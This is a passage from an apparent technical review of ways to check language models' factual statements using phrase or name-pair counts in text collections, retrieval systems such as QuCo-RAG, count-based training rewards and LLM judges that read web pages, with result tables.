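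Counts of name pairs also depend less on wording than counts of longer phrases such as "completion of tower of london". The collections differ too, since a Wikipedia article about a film is likely to name its director, while a phrase can appear in a trillion tokens of web text for any reason.

### Learned weights and the Bing formula

The formula in Singhania's thesis divides a candidate's Bing hit count h by its rank r. A classifier could use the same two numbers but learn their weights from labelled answers:

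log odds(correct) = a + b log(h + 1) − c log r

Ranking by h/r is the same as setting b and c to 1, apart from the added 1 that allows for zero hits. In the invented Bing example for Germany, this ranking put Italy first, because Italy had 4,800 hits and Poland only 900. If the labelled answers instead give b = 0.25 and c = 1, the scores before taking logarithms are 5.5 for Poland, 3.3 for Austria, 2.3 for France and 2.1 for Italy, so all three true neighbours rank above Italy.

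Belgium, which had no hits, still comes last. A classifier with a separate weight for zero counts could learn how much a zero should lower confidence for each relation. For chemical compounds, where most true statements had no hits, the penalty would probably be small.

A smaller weight also limits the damage from absurd counts. Zhong and colleagues used a commercial service to search Google for the titles and authors of papers. A paper by H. White called "Is this tragic or comic", which nobody had cited, got 49.3 million results. Under the Bing formula, that count would outweigh a count of 900 by a factor of about 55,000, compared with a factor of 15 when b is 0.25.

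After Zhong and colleagues removed the highest fifth of the counts at each citation level, the average count rose with citations. They also tried Infini-gram, an index of large text collections, but its counts changed with capital letters and punctuation. They judged neither source reliable enough to use alone as a measure of how common a fact is.

A learned combination might therefore have made better use of Bing's counts, but neither Ni and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested relations with several correct answers, such as borders. Their classifiers could handle such relations because they judge each answer separately. However, counts might help less with borders than with film directors, since countries in the same region often appear together whether or not they share a border.

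### Counts as a training signal

Counts can also help train the language model itself, which then needs no counts when it answers. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, began by checking 700 sentences that a Llama model had written in answer to questions. They found that 24% of the sentences were true when the subject and object never appeared near each other in Wikipedia, compared with 81% when they did so at least 20 times. The count is informative, but a filter that dropped every sentence with a zero count would remove about one true sentence for every three false ones.

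During training, each sentence lost 0.2 points for a count of zero and 0.1 for a count of 1 to 4, and gained 0.1 for a count of 20 or more. The model also received a reward for a correct final answer.

Across five question sets, this raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 30.3% to 37.7%. The average was 32.6% without the counts and 32.5% without the reward for correct answers, so combining the two improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. As with Ni and colleagues' classifiers, counts were most useful alongside another source of information. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so it is unclear whether the model's confidence became more trustworthy.

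The count ignores the relation, so Fan and colleagues tried adding the relation words to the search whenever the count was at least 20. If nothing matched, they replaced the reward with a small penalty. This lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 66.2% to 61.3%, although they trained each version only once. The stricter search probably penalised true sentences that are worded differently in Wikipedia.

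## Systems that look up counts or read pages while answering

A system can respond to a low count by looking a fact up instead of deleting it. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions whose answers depend on several facts in a row. It uses two counts from a language model's training text to decide when to retrieve passages from Wikipedia.

In the first check, before the model answers, a program picks out the names in the question and looks up how often each one occurs in the training text. If the average count is below 1,000, the system searches Wikipedia using the question and adds the top three passages to the model's prompt.

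The second check runs after each sentence the model writes. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters turns the sentence into triples, and the system counts how often each triple's subject and object appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. If any triple has a count of zero, the system searches Wikipedia for the subject and relation, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare, so the first check retrieves passages, and the model correctly names the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then gives his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. The two names never appear together in the training text, so the system searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model changes its answer to Małgorzata Braunek, the correct answer. An earlier system, DRAGIN, which retrieves when the model's own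 signals show uncertainty, failed on this question. The model named the wrong director with high confidence, and DRAGIN then searched for that man's mother.

The search query leaves out the object because the object may be wrong. The count leaves out the relation because people word the same relation in different ways. One page might say that someone "worked at" a company and another that the company "employed" them, but both are likely to use the same names.

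### Fast counts from a fixed collection

The counts come from Infini-gram (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), an index built from suffix arrays, the sorted lists of text positions that Zhang and colleagues also used. One search finds the first occurrence of a phrase in the list, another finds the last, and the distance between them gives the count. Unlike a Bing hit count, this count is exact and changes only if the collection changes.

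Counting a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 20 milliseconds, even if the phrase is 1,000 tokens long. At that speed, the 42,000 lookups needed to repeat the Bing test with exact phrases would take 14 minutes.

The index needs 7 bytes of disk per token, or about 28 terabytes for the 4 trillion tokens that Min and colleagues searched. A compressed version, described in *Infini-gram mini* (2025), needs 0.59 terabytes for the Pile, compared with about 2.7 for the original, but its queries take seconds.

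Infini-gram estimates the count for a pair of names if either name has more than 50,000 matches, according to *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its public interface. It checks a random sample of 50,000 documents that contain that name. Suppose "Germany" has 10 million matches, each in a different document, and a small town's name appears near it in 100 of them. The sample covers one document in 200, so the chance of missing all 100 is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 0.61.

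Users can raise the limit to 500,000, which would cut that chance to 0.6%. Min and colleagues used the public interface but don't report the limit they used, so some of their zeros may be sampling errors.

### Results on OLMo-2 and other models

Min and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA. They scored it by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. The main tests used OLMo-2 models, whose training text is public. For the Llama, Qwen and GPT models, they used OLMo-2's training text as a stand-in.

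Each cell gives the exact-match percentages for 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, in that order. The third column gives the best result without QuCo-RAG. The alternatives included retrieving once, retrieving after every sentence, and four systems that rely on the model's own uncertainty.

| Model | No retrieval | Best alternative | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.1 / 22.6 | 25.3 / 29.7 | 32.7 / 35.3 |
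| OLMo-2 13B | 28.5 / 24.4 | 29.7 / 29.7 | 41.7 / 35.0 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 33.3 / 22.0 | 37.4 / 30.8 | 46.8 / 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5 / 20.3 | 33.5 / 33.5 | 38.4 / 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.4 / 21.6 | 35.9 / 38.6 | 50.0 / 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 / 40.1 | 60.0 / 40.1 | 64.6 / 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1 / 37.7 | 51.0 / 42.9 | 59.7 / 48.4 |

QuCo-RAG beat the best alternative by 5 to 12 points on the OLMo-2 models and by 3 to 14 points on the others. Min and colleagues attribute the gains on the other models to overlap between training collections, which is consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that different collections rank facts similarly. But a zero count, like a web hit count, could also be evidence from outside the model that a sentence is false. In that case, the collection wouldn't need to resemble the model's training text.

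Both GPT models did worse with OpenAI's built-in web search than with no retrieval. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1% to 8.9% and GPT-5-chat from 37.7% to 19.8%. Min and colleagues suggest that the search results were noisy and that the models' search wasn't designed for such complex questions.

Exact match may also have penalised correct answers that were worded differently. On 2WikiMultihopQA, web search lowered GPT-5-chat's exact match from 50.1% to 48.3% but raised its F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers, from 67.0% to 69.8%. QuCo-RAG also had the advantage of searching only Wikipedia, the source of the questions. It reads passages as well as looking up counts, so the comparison doesn't show that counting works better than reading.

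### The value of the counts and of the retrieved text

The counts add no facts, so any gain depends on what the system retrieves. This table shows the smallest OLMo-2 model's results on 2WikiMultihopQA when Min and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| Method | Exact match | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 20.1% | 0 |
| Retrieve once for every question | 23.7% | 1.00 |
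| Retrieve after every sentence | 21.1% | 4.96 |
| Name check only | 27.6% | 0.76 |
| Pair check only | 30.2% | 1.82 |
| Both checks | 32.7% | 2.61 |

There is fairly good evidence that the name check helps choose when to retrieve. The method with the check uses the same search query as the one that retrieves once for every question, but it scores 3.9 points higher with fewer retrievals. For questions about common names, the extra passages seem to have done more harm than good.

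The pair check also helped with common names. When the names in a question averaged more than 5,000 occurrences, the first check retrieved nothing, but the pair check still raised exact match from 25.9% without retrieval to 42.6%.

It is less clear whether QuCo-RAG's advantage comes from the zero count. Retrieving after every sentence did much worse, but that method uses the whole last sentence as its query, including any mistakes. Much of the difference may come from QuCo-RAG's shorter query. A fairer test would apply QuCo-RAG's query and rewriting step to randomly chosen sentences, or to those where the model was least confident. Min and colleagues don't report such a test.

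Changes that made the pair check retrieve more often also tended to raise accuracy. Narrowing the window from 2,000 tokens to 50 increased retrievals from 2.39 to 2.77 per question and exact match from 31.4% to 32.8%. Requiring a count of at least 20, instead of 1, increased retrievals to 3.23 and exact match to 34.3%. Part of the gain may come from looking up more facts, regardless of how the system chooses them. Small differences aren't reliable, though, since the standard settings scored 32.7% in one run and 31.5% in another.

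### How accurate is the zero-count alarm?

Min and colleagues measured how many false sentences the pair check catches, but not how many true ones it flags by mistake. They took 200 wrong answers from each set of questions and used GPT-5.2 to find the false sentences. The check had flagged 190 of the 385 false sentences (49%). In 63% of the sentences it missed, the subject and object appeared together in the training text, but the model had stated the wrong relation between them.

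How much a zero count should lower confidence depends on a missing figure, the share of true sentences that have a zero count. If that share is 5%, a zero is about ten times as likely for a false sentence as for a true one. If it is 40%, a zero is only 1.2 times as likely and is weak evidence that the sentence is false. The closest available measurement comes from Fan and colleagues, who found that 24% of sentences with a zero count in Wikipedia were true. A larger collection should contain more of the true pairs, but it would also contain more of the false ones.

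Unnecessary retrieval can make answers worse, although Min and colleagues argue that a false alarm adds only a little time. Retrieving once for every question lowered Llama 3's exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA from 29.5% to 12.9%, and Qwen2.5's from 26.4% to 23.0%. A false alarm in QuCo-RAG is still less damaging than one in the Bing test, where filtering deleted the answer, because QuCo-RAG gives the model another chance to write the correct one.

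This difference matters for a stricter version of the check. When the subject and object appear together, this version searches for the exact phrase combining the subject, relation and object, and retrieves passages if it finds no match. This raised the share of false sentences caught from 49% to 79% and the exact-match score by 2.1 to 2.4 points, but it also increased retrievals by 39% to 51%.

The stricter check probably flags many true sentences too, because long phrases are often missing from a collection. When Zhang and colleagues searched their models' training text for phrases from TriviaQA questions, they found no match for 0.03% of two-token phrases, 15% of four-token phrases and 32% of five-token phrases. Deleting every sentence without an exact match would lose many true facts. Looking those sentences up improved the answers.

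### When zero is a warning and when it isn't

According to Min and colleagues, a zero count in the pair check strongly suggests an error, but a positive count doesn't show that the relation is right. For example, "Germany" must appear near "Italy", "Russia" and every other wrong country on BERT's list of Germany's neighbours somewhere in 4 trillion tokens, so an exact count wouldn't flag any of them.

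Names with several meanings can also produce misleading matches. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, give the example of Mathieu Amalric, an actor in the film *Munich*. Pages about the film would raise the hit count for the false claim that Amalric was born in the city of Munich. Hu and colleagues used language models to build a database of 1.6 million people, places and other things, about 132,000 of which share a name with at least one other entry.

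A true fact can have a zero count because one thing has several names. The same database has 2.3 million names for its 1.6 million entries. If a sentence uses "NYC", a count misses pages that say "New York City". A collection from 2024 also lacks facts from 2025, and some true facts about obscure subjects may not appear in it.

A zero count therefore means different things for well-known and obscure subjects. The table shows this with invented figures, assuming that half of all claims are true.

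| Subject | True claims with a zero count | False claims with a zero count | Chance of being true after a zero | Chance of being true after a positive count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Obscure | 60% | 95% | 0.39 | 0.89 |

For a well-known subject, a count of zero is strong evidence against a claim, while a positive count is weak evidence for it. For an obscure subject, the positive count is the stronger evidence. Few pages mention the subject, so a true claim often has a count of zero, and the subject seldom appears near a wrong object by chance. A positive count is weaker evidence if the model tends to choose wrong objects that do appear with the subject, as GPT-J did when it gave London as Tim Mitchell's birthplace.

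QuCo-RAG partly allows for this by retrieving passages about rare names before the model answers. Its pair check, however, treats every zero the same.

### Reading the results instead of counting them

Once a search has found pages that mention both names in a triple, a language model can read them and judge whether they support the triple. Several studies use this method to check GPTKB, a series of databases that researchers built by asking OpenAI models for facts, then asking for more facts about the people, places and things in the answers.

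*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) describes the first version. To check a triple, the researchers searched the web for its subject and object but not its relation, as in a co-occurrence count. A model then read the first five snippets and judged whether they supported the triple, without using its own knowledge. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) and *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) report similar checks on later databases, along with human checks. In *GPTKB 2.0*, the automatic judge was an AI agent.

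| Database | Judge | Triples checked | True or supported | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPTKB | Model reading five snippets | 1,000 | 31% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | Automatic, with web search | 1,000 | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | People | 100 | 75% | 14% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | Automatic, with web search | 1,000 | 92.8% | 0.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | People | 200 | 94.5% | 2.0% |

The rise from 31% to 92.8% doesn't show that the checking improved, because newer models produced the later databases and the researchers also changed how they checked them. In the first test, the judge rated 61% of triples as merely plausible. Many of the snippets presumably came from pages that mentioned both names, and such pages would have counted as hits.

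The automatic and human judges gave similar shares of true triples, but they may not have agreed on each triple. Their shares of false triples differed more. The automatic judge found more errors than people did in GPTKB v1.5 and fewer in GPTKB 2.0, where the 2.0% that people found was only four triples.

To check a triple, a reader also needs to know which subject it is about, such as whether "Munich" means the city or the film. Hiding the descriptions of the subjects in GPTKB 2.0 lowered the share of triples judged true from 92.8% to 80%.

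In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) compared a judge model's decisions directly with people's. They asked 20 models for facts, in the form of triples, about subjects from Wikipedia, and collected each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. The judge, Gemma 4 26B, read the ten passages most relevant to each triple and decided whether they supported it, contradicted it or did neither. This method resembles factuality scores such as FActScore, which splits a model's text into separate claims and checks each one against retrieved passages.

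In a check of 200 decisions, the judge agreed with people 83% of the time, the best result of the seven judges tested. Models had done better on FEVER, a similar fact-checking task, reaching more than 92% accuracy by 2024. Giordano and Razniewski note that the human judges also make mistakes.

Systems that read pages face a problem similar to the zero-count problem. If the judge finds no support for a triple, the evidence may be on a page it was not given. In a sample of 100 subjects, 20 web pages contained only 41% of the information found in 200 pages.

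### Cost and speed

Reading pages is much slower than counting phrases. Each set of 2,000 judgments took Giordano and Razniewski 1 to 1.5 hours, or about 2 to 3 seconds each, roughly 100 times as long as an Infini-gram phrase count. At those speeds, checking all 38 million triples in Hu and colleagues' database one at a time would take over two years by reading pages, or about nine days with one phrase count per triple. Running checks in parallel would shorten both times.

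Collecting the pages took about two more minutes per subject, but the search service cost only $55 for about 11,000 subjects. A system could save time by counting first and reading pages only when the count is low, but it would miss errors with high counts, such as Italy in the list of Germany's neighbours.

### What reading can and can't fix

A judge that reads the pages can check whether they state the relation in question. It can ignore pages that mention Germany and Austria without saying that they share a border, accept "shares a frontier with" as support, and recognise a denial such as "Neither Belgium nor Germany borders Italy".

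Passages can also contradict a claim, which a count can't do. For instance, GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect of the Donald L. Conner House and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference text contradicted both claims. For such an obscure building, even correct details might have had a count of zero.

Reading helps with dates only if the judge receives the right pages. If every passage about Kazakhstan's capital came from 2020, the judge would find support only for the old name, Nur-Sultan. The query also affects which pages the judge receives. Searching for the subject and object, as in the first GPTKB check, tends to return pages that mention the proposed answer, while QuCo-RAG's search for the subject and relation is more likely to return pages that give a different answer.

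False pages, including AI-written ones, remain a problem because these judges check whether a passage supports a claim, not whether the passage is true. Copied pages can also fill several of the ten places in the judge's evidence.

Giordano and Razniewski told their judge to leave a triple undecided if the passages conflicted. One false page can therefore leave a triple undecided even when nine others are accurate. The judge can also accept a false claim that appears on three copied pages if no other passage contradicts it.

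A system could instead count the independent pages judged to support a claim. This would keep the evidence from repeated mentions but exclude pages that merely contain the right words. None of these studies tested that approach. If one model judged every page, its misreadings could add up, as repeated extraction errors did in Google's 2014 system.
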